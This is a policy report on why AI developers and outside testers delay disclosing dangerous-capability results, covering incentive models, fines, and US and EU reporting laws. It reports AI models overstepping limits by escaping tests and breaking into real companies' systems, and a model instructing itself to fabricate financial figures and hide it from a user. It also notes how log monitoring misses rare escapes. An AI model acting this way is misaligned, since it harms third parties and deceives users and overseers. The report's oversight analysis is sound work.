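A laboratory can still hide poor results if part of its audience doesn't notice that they are missing. Suppose everyone knows that the laboratory has a result, but a share n of the audience still estimates 0.5 when it hears nothing. If the laboratory cares about the audience's average estimate, it withholds results below n/(1 + n). It hides everything below 0.17 if one person in five is inattentive, and everything below 0.33 if half the audience is. The principal can make missing results harder to overlook by publishing a list of all registered tests, with a blank beside each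 one that has no reported result.

A regulator could instead announce that it will treat silence as the worst result. Laboratories would then disclose every result if the regulator were the only audience they cared about, but the policy is unfair to laboratories that have no result. If only half of the laboratories have results, the regulator would assign a 0 to the other half, even though its best estimate for them is 0.5.

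### When the reporter would rather not know

A reporter who expects a bad result to cause trouble may choose not to run the test. Economists call this strategic ignorance. Whether it helps the reporter depends on whether the audience can see the choice.

Suppose first that the audience cannot see whether a company has run a test, and that raising the audience's estimate from 0 to 1 would be worth $10 million to the company. If the audience expects no test, its estimate after silence is 0.5. The company could then test in secret and publish only a result above 0.5, which would raise its expected payoff by $1.25 million. If the audience expects a test, its estimate after silence is 0, and testing raises the company's expected payoff by $5 million. A test that costs $3 million is therefore worth running only if the audience expects it. A principal may be able to change behaviour just by establishing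 that testing is normal, so that silence looks suspicious.

A complete public record removes this pressure. Everyone can see when a company has not run the test, so its silence leaves the estimate at 0.5. If the company runs the test, it has to publish the result, and the estimate still averages 0.5. The company therefore expects no gain from testing, so any cost is enough to deter it. Registration prevents companies from hiding results, but on its own it can also discourage them from testing.

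The principal can restore the incentive by making something the reporter wants depend on evidence. In the running example, suppose a developer may release a model whenever the forecast is below 5%. The forecast for an untested model is 2%, so the developer can already release it. A test has a 21% chance of raising the forecast to 7.5% and blocking the release, so the developer prefers not to test. If the limit is 1% instead, the developer cannot release the model without testing it, and a test has a 79% chance of lowering the forecast to 0.5%, which would allow the release.

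## Find out why developers delay disclosing dangerous-capability tests

A developer that does run the test, and gets a worrying result, still has to decide when to tell anyone. It can disclose the result now, later or never:

| What is at stake | Disclose now | Disclose later | Never disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Customers or officials may demand a pause | The launch goes ahead and the bad news follows | The launch goes ahead unless someone else reveals the result |
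| Rivals | They learn how capable the model is, and may check their own | The developer keeps its lead for a while | They may repeat the same mistake |
| Liability | The developer creates a written admission | It has to explain why it waited | Silence looks like concealment if harm follows |
| Security | Attackers may learn of a flaw that is still open | The developer can close the flaw first | Others with the same flaw leave it open |
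| Reputation | It gets the most attention, and credit for candour | It shares the blame with those who spoke earlier | It loses nothing unless the result comes out |
| Time to fix or confirm | A false alarm may become public | The developer can repeat the test | No outsider ever checks the result |

### What waiting is worth

The release date is probably the biggest reason for delay at a company that is about to launch a product. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) point out in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that people tend to choose the AI system that others already use, so whoever releases first gains a lot. A developer that can guess when its rivals will release therefore has a soft deadline of its own. Bova and colleagues also describe two ways to play down a result without hiding it. Under a tight deadline, staff may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and put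 their effort into justifying the dismissal. They may also report a risk only as it stands after safety measures, even if those measures are new and untried.

Suppose a model will earn its developer $10 million a week and goes on sale in four weeks. If the developer discloses a worrying result now, it has a 25% chance of having to postpone the launch by four weeks, so disclosure costs it $10 million on average. If it stays silent until the launch, there is a 5% chance each week that somebody else reveals the result, which would cost it $40 million in lost sales and trust. The chance of exposure over four weeks is 18.5%, so silence costs $7.4 million on average and the developer waits. If an outside tester also has the result and the weekly chance rises to 15%, silence costs $19.1 million on average and the developer discloses. The two choices cost the same when the weekly chance of exposure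 is about 7%.

These numbers are invented, but the earlier payments are small compared with them. In the running example, a laboratory lost $26,800 by holding back a positive result for two months.

Disclosure can also bring political trouble. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Another developer would learn from this that disclosure can harm its interests, even if it thinks the demand was reasonable.

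An outside tester has no model to launch, but the developers it reports on are usually its customers. Irregular, the firm at the centre of the 2026 record, raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. A tester may lose a client by publishing that client's bad result, or lose the public trust that makes its approval worth buying if it keeps quiet.

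A tester has less reason to report promptly when the report also exposes its own errors, and in this case the tester's mistake was part of the news. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a security expert who called keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures".

### Delay that protects the public

A delay protects the public if publishing at once would help somebody do harm, and if the developer uses the time to remove that danger. Closing a flaw in another company's live system is the clearest example. A delay protects the developer if outsiders would be just as safe, or safer, with the result in public. The two often overlap, since a developer that is honestly repairing a flaw also benefits from the quiet. A principal can ask four questions to tell them apart:

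- **What exactly is dangerous to publish?** Usually it is the method or the victim's name. The fact that something happened is much less useful to an attacker.
- **Whom has the developer told privately?** Someone who is waiting for a repair has to tell the people who can make it.
- **What will end the delay?** A repair or a repeated test is a good answer. A product launch or a rival's announcement is not.
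- **Would good news have waited as long?** A developer that needs three weeks to confirm a bad result should need about as long for a reassuring one.

Of the reasons developers delay disclosure, needing time to confirm a result is the hardest for outsiders to judge. In the running example, after a first positive result, there is still a 92.5% chance that the model does not have the capability, so a developer can sincerely want a second test before alarming anyone. The developer can still give the principal the first result confidentially, marked as unconfirmed.

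### What tests reveal about the lower bound of capability

Bova and colleagues built a model of what a principal loses when testing falls behind. They place all dangers on a single scale, y, where higher numbers mean more severe capabilities. The AI system has a true level, y_t, which rises over time. Tests look for danger at different levels, and the estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects it. Tests for levels above y_t always come out negative, because the model assumes no false alarms. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true level, which may be higher.

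How far the bound falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests at each level, r(u). The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t

This is the chance that every test between x and the true level misses. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate falls short of the truth by 1/k on average, once y_t is well above zero. (The paper defines this bias as the estimate minus the truth, which is negative, although its text calls it positive. The size is what matters.)

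In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the true level rises by one per time step, and the principal wants to know when it passes 5. The published results match sensitivities of 2 for good tests and 0.5 for poor ones. In two of the four cases, testing nearly stops above level 6, where the sensitivity falls to 0.1.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing by level 10 | Average lag when someone notices |
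|---|---|---|
| Good at every level | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| Poor at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Good up to level 6, almost none above | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Poor up to level 6, almost none above | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The average lag in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it leaves out crossings that nobody notices. If the principal sets its threshold above the level where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% even with the better tests.

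Competition can produce this pattern. In one simulation by Bova and colleagues, developers fund good tests at first, then cut the budget as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, which may convince everyone that they understand the danger. Then the systems become too capable for the tests to measure, and the gap between the estimated and actual danger grows quickly. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, because errors build up if the principal funds only the nearby tests, and it can't see the trend toward a severe danger if it tests only for that.

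### What late reports do to the estimate

The model covers late and weak testing, but not a developer that tests on time and reports late. That case needs only a small extension. Suppose the danger rises by g levels a month and every result reaches the principal d months late. The published estimate then falls short by about

1/k + g × d

If the danger rises by one level every six months, a three-month delay adds 0.5 to the shortfall. With good tests (k = 2), this doubles the shortfall from 0.5 to 1, so the principal is no better off than with prompt reports from tests half as sensitive.

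A principal that knows d can correct the estimate by adding g × d, but not if developers choose the delay case by case. The estimate depends only on the highest detection reported, so developers can hold it down by delaying that one report, even if they promptly publish all their reports about lesser dangers. If detections at different levels are independent, the next-highest one is another 1/k lower on average, so delaying the highest also doubles the shortfall.

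Delay can also distort the trend. Suppose developers wait longer as results become more alarming, with the delay growing by a fifth of a month every month. The published estimate of the danger then rises only 0.83 times as fast as the true one. Bova and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on past trends will be late to notice a sudden acceleration, and a growing delay in disclosure would make them notice it even later.

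The model is more useful for finding the direction of the errors than their size, so it doesn't give a principal numbers to use directly. Bova and colleagues considered applying it to published tests, but concluded that the sensitivities would be hard to infer and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests also give false alarms, which would push the estimate up.

### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

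The company Irregular runs simulated break-ins to find out whether new models could help attackers. In 2026, some of its tests gave models internet access by mistake, and the models entered the systems of real organisations. These were accidents during dangerous-capability tests rather than test results, but there is an unusually well-dated record of who knew about them and how long each party took to disclose them.

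| Case | Developer learned | Whom it or the tester told privately | Public account | Days from learning to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | Irregular and the affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July | 6 |
| OpenAI, tests by Irregular | 29 July, from Irregular | Affected parties, no date given | 4 August | 6 |
| OpenAI, tests by the UK government | 3 August, from the testers | – | 4 August | 1 |
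| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | Affected parties, no date given | 5 August | 5 to 9 |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | Authorities and the three companies, no dates given | 18 September | 49 to 53 |

The ranges take "late July" to mean 27 to 31 July, since Irregular itself learned of the problem on the 27th.

**Anthropic.** On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that this prompted the company to review its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and found three incidents the next day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it searched. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to reach the three affected organisations. The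 two it reached had not noticed anything.

Anthropic informed the tester, Irregular, though later accounts give the impression that Irregular informed all the developers. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports Irregular's statement of 18 September that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is consistent with Anthropic having informed the firm, because it says the firm acted after working on the issue with one of its customers.

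OpenAI (2026) published two sets of incidents on 4 August. Irregular had told OpenAI about one set on 29 July, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, had told it about the other on 3 August. AISI had detected unusual activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It identified 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another developer's.

AISI is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on developers for its income. It still took six days to tell OpenAI what it had found, as long as Anthropic and OpenAI took to publish. About a week therefore seems a realistic time for checking what happened, at least for an organisation that treats the matter as urgent.

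Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information had already published the story in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on unnamed sources. Irregular's statement is the source for the date Meta learned of the breach. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter, dated 7 August, asking Meta to provide by 7 September a time-stamped account of when it detected the activity, when it notified the victims and whether it told any federal agency.

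Google kept three breaches from the public for about seven weeks and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It told the Guardian, as cited in The Irish Times, that it had not thought public disclosure necessary because its model did no damage. By Google's account, the model stopped in all three cases, and Google made sure that the affected companies knew.

The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI says Irregular's tests were a separate matter. OpenAI's account is safer to use because OpenAI ran the tests that led to the breach and had to investigate both matters.

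### Most of the delay came before anyone knew

The day counts in the table start when the developer learned of the breach, which was long after the breach itself. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April. At least twelve weeks passed before anyone noticed it, and the public heard six days later. Google's breaches happened in May, at least eight weeks before Irregular told Google about them. News reports sometimes confuse the date of a breach with the date it was discovered. For example, TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* places Anthropic's incidents in July, which is when Anthropic found them.

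The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had also broken into Hugging Face until Hugging Face said publicly that unknown AI models had attacked it. No payment for prompt reporting could have made OpenAI disclose the break-in earlier, because its staff did not know about it.

Irregular explains why such events are hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a simulated attack are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about nearly everything. Developers usually want answers within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read logs.

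This makes it unclear when a signal arrives. The evidence was in the logs from April, but the signal arrived only when somebody read them. A rule that measures delay from when a developer learns of the evidence would reward developers for not reading their logs. The principal should therefore also require developers to review their logs within a stated time after each test.

### What one disclosure set off

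OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's findings led Irregular to search its own, and by the end of the month Irregular had told the other developers. Within ten days, one public report had led to the discovery of breaches that four companies and their tester had missed for weeks or months. Privately notifying Hugging Face alone would not have led to these discoveries. OpenAI's report therefore made a large marginal contribution, as earlier sections use the term, and most of the benefit went to people whom OpenAI could not have identified in advance.

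Separate disclosures also make it hard to tell how many independent pieces of evidence there are. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, observes that the public heard about a series of breakouts at different companies, although most of them came from one problem at one supplier. In the running example, four independent positive results would raise the probability of the capability from 2% to 84%, but one result reported four times should raise it only to 7.5%. Irregular thinks the incidents are weak evidence of what any particular model can do, because most of them involved the same site, which was so poorly protected that most leading models could enter it easily.

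The tester, Irregular, could have prevented this confusion, because only it knew about all four developers. But Irregular writes that it timed its account to follow its customers' public comments, "out of respect for their respective processes". Its undated post was online by 16 August, a month before Google spoke, and doesn't name any developer. A principal that wants a complete account needs the tester to report directly to it.

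### The Medicare case and OpenAI's incident reports

In another case from the same summer, an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, reportedly took place in June. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of between 10 and 40 days. A 10-day delay would be close to the week or so that the other cases took, and a 40-day delay would be close to the length of Google's silence, so the case is hard to judge without the exact day in August. Google told the affected companies but not the public, whereas here the affected government itself had to wait.

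Six days later, on 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised to disclose such incidents more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the commitment covers incidents during development, testing and use, even if they caused no harm and are not part of a wider pattern. In one of the six, a model put research data on the internet without permission. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial figures and conceal this from the user.

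OpenAI's rule about harm matters most here because it would rule out Google's reason for staying silent, which was that its model had done no damage. The rule also means that a developer does not have to judge whether its own model did harm, which it is badly placed to do. However, a promise about which incidents to report does not settle how soon to report them, and timing is the deciding issue in the Medicare case.

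OpenAI says that the six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. They cannot show this because OpenAI chose them and did not say how many runs they came from. Anthropic's account is more informative because it gives both the number of runs searched and the number involved. The principal should ask for both numbers with every incident report.

### What companies tell investors

Bad news about AI might also appear in annual reports to investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 filings with the US securities regulator by over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mention risks from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the statements are generic or give little detail about what the company is doing about the risk.

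US public companies also have to file a report when certain major events happen. Between November 2022 and September 2025, 1,741 companies filed such reports in connection with AI. Judging by the filings' categories rather than their full text, nearly all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and partnerships, and safety rarely came up. This suggests a principal cannot rely on investor disclosures to learn about incidents, but it does not show how often companies deliberately withhold them. A company may not have known about an incident, or may have thought it too small to matter to investors, and privately held companies generally do not file such reports.

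Companies are expected to mention AI risk, but a company can do that with a sentence that would be true of any company. This is a soft claim, in the sense used earlier. The company gives up nothing by making it, and readers have no reason to change their forecasts, whereas they would if the company reported a dated event.

### Which explanations fit the record

Several of the theories in this report can account for part of what happened.

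| Explanation | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Silence is safe while outsiders don't know that a result exists | Google spoke only after a newspaper had the story | Anthropic published although the victims it reached had noticed nothing |
| Bad news elsewhere draws out results that companies were withholding | Three developers spoke within a week, soon after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July | Anthropic had no result to withhold on that date |
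| Companies wait for their peers, to share the blame | Meta and Google followed others | Press reports seem to have decided when both spoke |
| Companies need time to confirm and repair | Six days for both Anthropic and OpenAI | Irregular says it had resolved the issue before 30 July |
| Companies wait until a product is out | Meta spoke a day after a launch | The Information's report explains the date equally well |
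| Later reports add too little to seem worth making | Irregular calls Google's breaches part of the same issue | They showed that a fourth developer was involved |

The launch in the fifth row was Muse Code, Meta's first coding agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Meta did not choose the day The Information published, although a launch and a disclosure on consecutive days look suspicious.

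Repair time can explain the first week of delay but not the rest, at least for the fault in Irregular's tests. Google could have had reason to wait longer if the affected companies needed time to secure their own systems, but it gave a different reason. The remaining explanations for the next six weeks are a sincere view that harmless incidents need no announcement, or a wish to avoid bad publicity. In either case, a developer would notify the victims privately, tell no one else, and confirm the incident as soon as a journalist asked.

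One such case is weak evidence of a company's motive. Suppose a seven-week silence is 1.5 times as likely from a company that wants to avoid bad publicity as from one that sincerely thinks the incident unimportant. Someone who began with even odds should put the probability that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity at 60%. Getting above 95% would take eight independent cases like this one.

The record contains far fewer than eight independent cases. Four of its five rows involve the same tester, the same fault and nearly the same week of discovery, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Once Anthropic had published, the others also knew that the story was likely to come out, which would have given even a secretive developer a reason to disclose. And the record includes only breaches that eventually became public, so it would look the same if three more developers had received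 the same call from a tester and said nothing.

To tell the explanations apart, a principal would need to know when each test ran, when someone first read the logs, when the tester told the developer, when the developer told the people affected, and when it planned to release the model. Companies do not normally publish these dates. The principal would also need them for reassuring results. If a developer takes a week to share good news and seven weeks to share bad news from the same kind of test, neither repair time nor slow paperwork is likely to explain the difference.

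## Set deadlines, penalties and protections for dangerous-capability results

A law can require developers to report dates and results that they do not volunteer. But most of the relevant laws in December 2026 require reports of harm, and a worrying test result does no harm by itself.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test. Among state laws, California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them detailed ways to comply.

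The most detailed proposal in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Trahan has since been rewriting it. The new version would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). No new bill text had appeared by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), so the table gives the July version.

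| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Clock and deadline | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, or certain deception by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
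| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incidents", such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office, which must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
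| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or certain deception by a model | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk | Commerce Department, confidentially, and state attorneys general who opt in; police in the 24-hour cases | Up to $1 million for each day of a violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to others | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day |
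| American AI Security Act (bill) | A planned release or a major change to a model | Before release; the review takes 30 days, or 60 with an extension | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally waits for the review |

California can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The New York deadline in the table comes from Fisher Phillips, whose summary describes the Act before the state amended it in March 2026. According to Davis Polk, the New York office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so a new federal law could quickly change the duty there.

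### Must a developer report a test result alone?

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a positive result on a dangerous-capability test does not count as an incident. New York's definition, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes a model's deception only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Fischer and Presta say no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition either.

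A result can still come out later, in a routine report. California requires developers to publish a risk assessment with each new frontier model and to send the state an assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. New York requires the same report at release, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. So a developer with a positive result in January might mention it in a summary to the state in March, or publish it when the model is released in June.

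The EU also has no general duty to report a test result at once. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether the Act required this, because the attack caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Developers that follow the code of practice do give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, including test results, around the time of release.

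The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to report a test result alone within 72 hours, but they would have to publish it at release. It goes further than the state laws by requiring reports of loss of control even if nobody was hurt, and by requiring very large developers to hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a new capability invalidates its earlier approval. That requirement is close to a duty to report a test result when no harm has occurred, but it falls on the verifier rather than the developer.

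The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover test results. It would have excluded the Hugging Face breach both because the breach began inside a structured test and because it involved an unreleased model. The American AI Security Act would cover test results, since it would require developers to give the NSA information about their safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the NSA would not receive a result from a model in internal use until the developer planned to release the model.

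Some proposals would explicitly require developers to report dangerous capabilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one such bill, dated 25 June. It is probably the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which LegiScan lists as introduced that day and still in committee. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, among other things, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

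None of these federal proposals is law. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry. The accord that AI executives signed with him in September is voluntary. For now, an American company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it, according to a September explainer on CNA.

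### When the clock should start

A reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" or "determination" gives the developer some control over when its report is due. Suppose a model escapes during a test that ends on day 0. An analyst reads the relevant log on day 5, and a committee classifies the event as an incident on day 30. Under a 15-day deadline, the developer can argue that the 15 days start with the committee's decision, so its report is due on day 45. Under the FRONTIER Act, it has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the report is due on day 8.

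The US rule for disclosing cybersecurity incidents to investors has the same weakness. According to CNA, public companies must disclose an incident within four business days, but the four days start when the company determines that the incident matters to investors.

Even a deadline that runs from "reasonable belief" doesn't start until somebody reads the logs, which took months in some of the 2026 cases. It is safer to count from the end of the test, which the supplier of the computing power can confirm. The developer then has to report by a fixed day, whether or not it has read the logs. But this gives developers a reason not to test, so they should also have to show test results before releasing a model, the same remedy that works against strategic ignorance.

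Short deadlines can also produce careless reports, so the principal can ask for a preliminary report within days and a full one later. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI admitted after the Medicare breach that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. They add that it sent the eventual notice to a general public inbox, which is a good reason to name the recipient in advance.

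However the law sets its deadline, the report should say when the developer first learned of the incident. New York requires reports to include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act's requirements are similar. Neither requires the date the developer learned of the incident, and without that date a regulator can't tell whether a report was prompt.

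### How large the penalty must be

A fine deters delay if

chance of discovery × fine ≥ gain from delay

If a late report counts as one violation, the most that a $1 million fine can do is limited. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $500,000, so it deters a 30-day delay only if the delay earns the developer less than about $16,700 a day. A fine for each late day does much better:

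| Chance of discovery | Largest daily gain that a single $1 million fine deters | Largest daily gain that $1 million a day deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,300 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $16,700 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $30,000 | $900,000 |

The developer in the earlier launch example avoided an expected loss of $10 million by staying silent for four weeks, or about $357,000 a day. A one-time fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if discovery were certain. A one-time fine also stops deterring delay after the first late day, because waiting another month does not increase it.

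Daily fines can also discourage a developer that is already late from coming forward. Suppose it is 20 days late and has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If it comes forward, it owes $20 million for certain, but if it stays silent, its expected fine is $10 million. The principal can solve this by charging developers who come forward on their own slightly less than the expected fine, here perhaps 45% of the full amount. The discount barely weakens deterrence, since a developer deciding on day 1 whether to delay still expects to pay nearly as much as it would without the discount.

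The principal can also raise the chance of discovery, which usually costs less than trying to collect larger fines. Registering tests makes a missing result visible, and an outside tester may find what the developer is hiding. Employees may also report it. If 40 people know about a result and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 55%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance, that rises to 80%. However, a developer might respond by telling only five people, which would cut the chance to 18% even with that protection and leave fewer staff able to fix the problem.

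### Does punishment silence reporters?

One objection to penalties is that regulators also punish developers for what their reports reveal. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Another developer could conclude that it should report more fully, or that reporting nothing is safer when the law is unclear.

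The size of this effect depends on the chance of discovery. Let L be what the developer loses when the principal learns the result, whoever reveals it. Let p be the chance that the principal learns of a hidden result anyway, and F the extra fine for hiding it. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

F ≥ L × (1 − p) / p

If the result would cost the developer $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine for hiding it must be at least $40 million. The minimum fine falls to $10 million if the chance of discovery is 50%, and to about $1.1 million if it is 90%. The objection is therefore strong when regulators rarely find hidden results and weak when a public register shows which results are missing.

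**Limited-use protection** reduces L. The principal promises not to use a report filed on time as evidence against the developer that filed it, but can still act on the danger reported. The promise should not cover late or false reports, or evidence that comes from elsewhere. It also can't remove the largest cost to a developer about to launch, which is a delayed release, because the principal wants the report partly so that it can postpone dangerous releases. The FRONTIER Act restricts access to incident reports, but its reporting section doesn't limit how the state attorneys general who receive them may use them.

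The principal can also limit the consequences of a report. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model by emergency order, including its internal use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a milder draft bill from Anthropic, under which the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A developer with a moderately bad result would have less to fear from reporting it, but the government could do little about a moderate danger.

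**Safe harbours** protect a reporter from lawsuits if it follows the rules. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers immunity from most claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. A verifier can still lose its licence if a model it approved proves unsafe, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception rewards verifiers for reporting weaknesses, but it could also make them flag every possible one, since the bill punishes missed dangers more clearly than false alarms. A score that penalises both errors would be better when the truth later becomes known.

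**Whistleblower channels** let employees report when their employer won't. SB 53 strengthens protections for employees who report safety violations, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public file confidential reports, but it omits the employment protections of an earlier draft, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Staff who use the channel could therefore lose their jobs. Confidentiality gives them little protection if only a few people knew the reported information, because their employer could guess who reported it.

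These protections work best with a penalty for delay. If a developer would gain $10 million by staying silent and nobody is likely to find out, immunity from a $1 million lawsuit won't persuade it to report.

### What deadlines for software flaws suggest

People who find flaws in software face a similar choice. If they publish a flaw at once, attackers can use it before the vendor has fixed it, but if they keep it secret indefinitely, the vendor has little reason to hurry. A common compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish after a fixed period.

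Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this choice in 2008. In their model, a public body sets the protected period, and the vendor then decides when to release the repair. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically repairs the flaw later than is best for society. The public body does best to shorten the period so that the vendor acts sooner.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same structure to powerful AI models that a developer first gives to selected defenders and later to everyone. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish their protections before the public release and before attackers get an equivalent capability elsewhere. If both of these random times follow the constant-rate pattern in Commey's model, the chance of success is

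μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start. Commey's baseline for well-equipped attackers is λ = 0.95 a year, or slightly over a year on average. If defenders need two months on average, a one-month head start succeeds 38% of the time, a three-month one 71% and a six-month one 84%. Even an unlimited delay succeeds only 86% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore comes in the first few months, and a request for a year of secrecy needs some other justification.

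The comparison with software supports separate deadlines for the confidential report and the public one. A principal should hear about a dangerous capability within days, while the public summary can wait for a repair. But although a software vendor can usually repair a flaw, a developer may be unable to remove a capability and have to restrict access to it instead. Vendors also hurry because an outsider knows about the flaw and will publish it. A developer that runs its own tests doesn't face that pressure unless somebody else tests the model too.

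### A worked scheme for three developers

The following scheme is the author's own, its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tried it. Three developers each plan to release a model. The chance that each model has the dangerous capability and the accuracy of the tests are the same as in the running example. The principal is a government office.

1. **Register.** Before testing, each developer and the outside tester register the method, the model version, the number of runs and what counts as positive. The computing supplier confirms when each test starts and ends.
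2. **Test twice.** The developer and the outside tester examine each model with different methods. Neither sees the other's result until both have reported. The principal chooses and pays the tester, so a developer can't drop it after a bad result.
3. **Report in confidence.** Both send a preliminary report and their logs to the office within seven days of the end of the test, even if the result is negative or unclear. The tester reports directly, without the developer's approval. The office gives punctual reports limited-use protection, but can warn other developers about a shared fault.
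4. **Decide.** If both results are negative, the release goes ahead. If they disagree, the office rereads both sets of logs before release. If both are positive, the release waits four weeks while another laboratory runs a third test.
5. **Penalise delay.** A late report costs $1 million a day, or 75% of that if the developer comes forward on its own. A false report costs at least $10 million.
6. **Publish.** The register is public from the start, with a blank beside each missing result. The office publishes a summary after three months, or at release if that is sooner, and withholds dangerous methods and the names of victims.
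7. **Score the tester.** A trusted panel with full access examines every model in month 12, whatever the earlier tests found. The principal then adds a time-weighted payment for the tester's contribution to the forecast.

About 63% of models would get two negative results, 32% one of each, and 5% two positives. With three models, there is a 15% chance of at least one pause. Two positive results raise the forecast to only 24.6%, so about three out of four pauses would affect a model without the capability. The third test should therefore be ready to start immediately.

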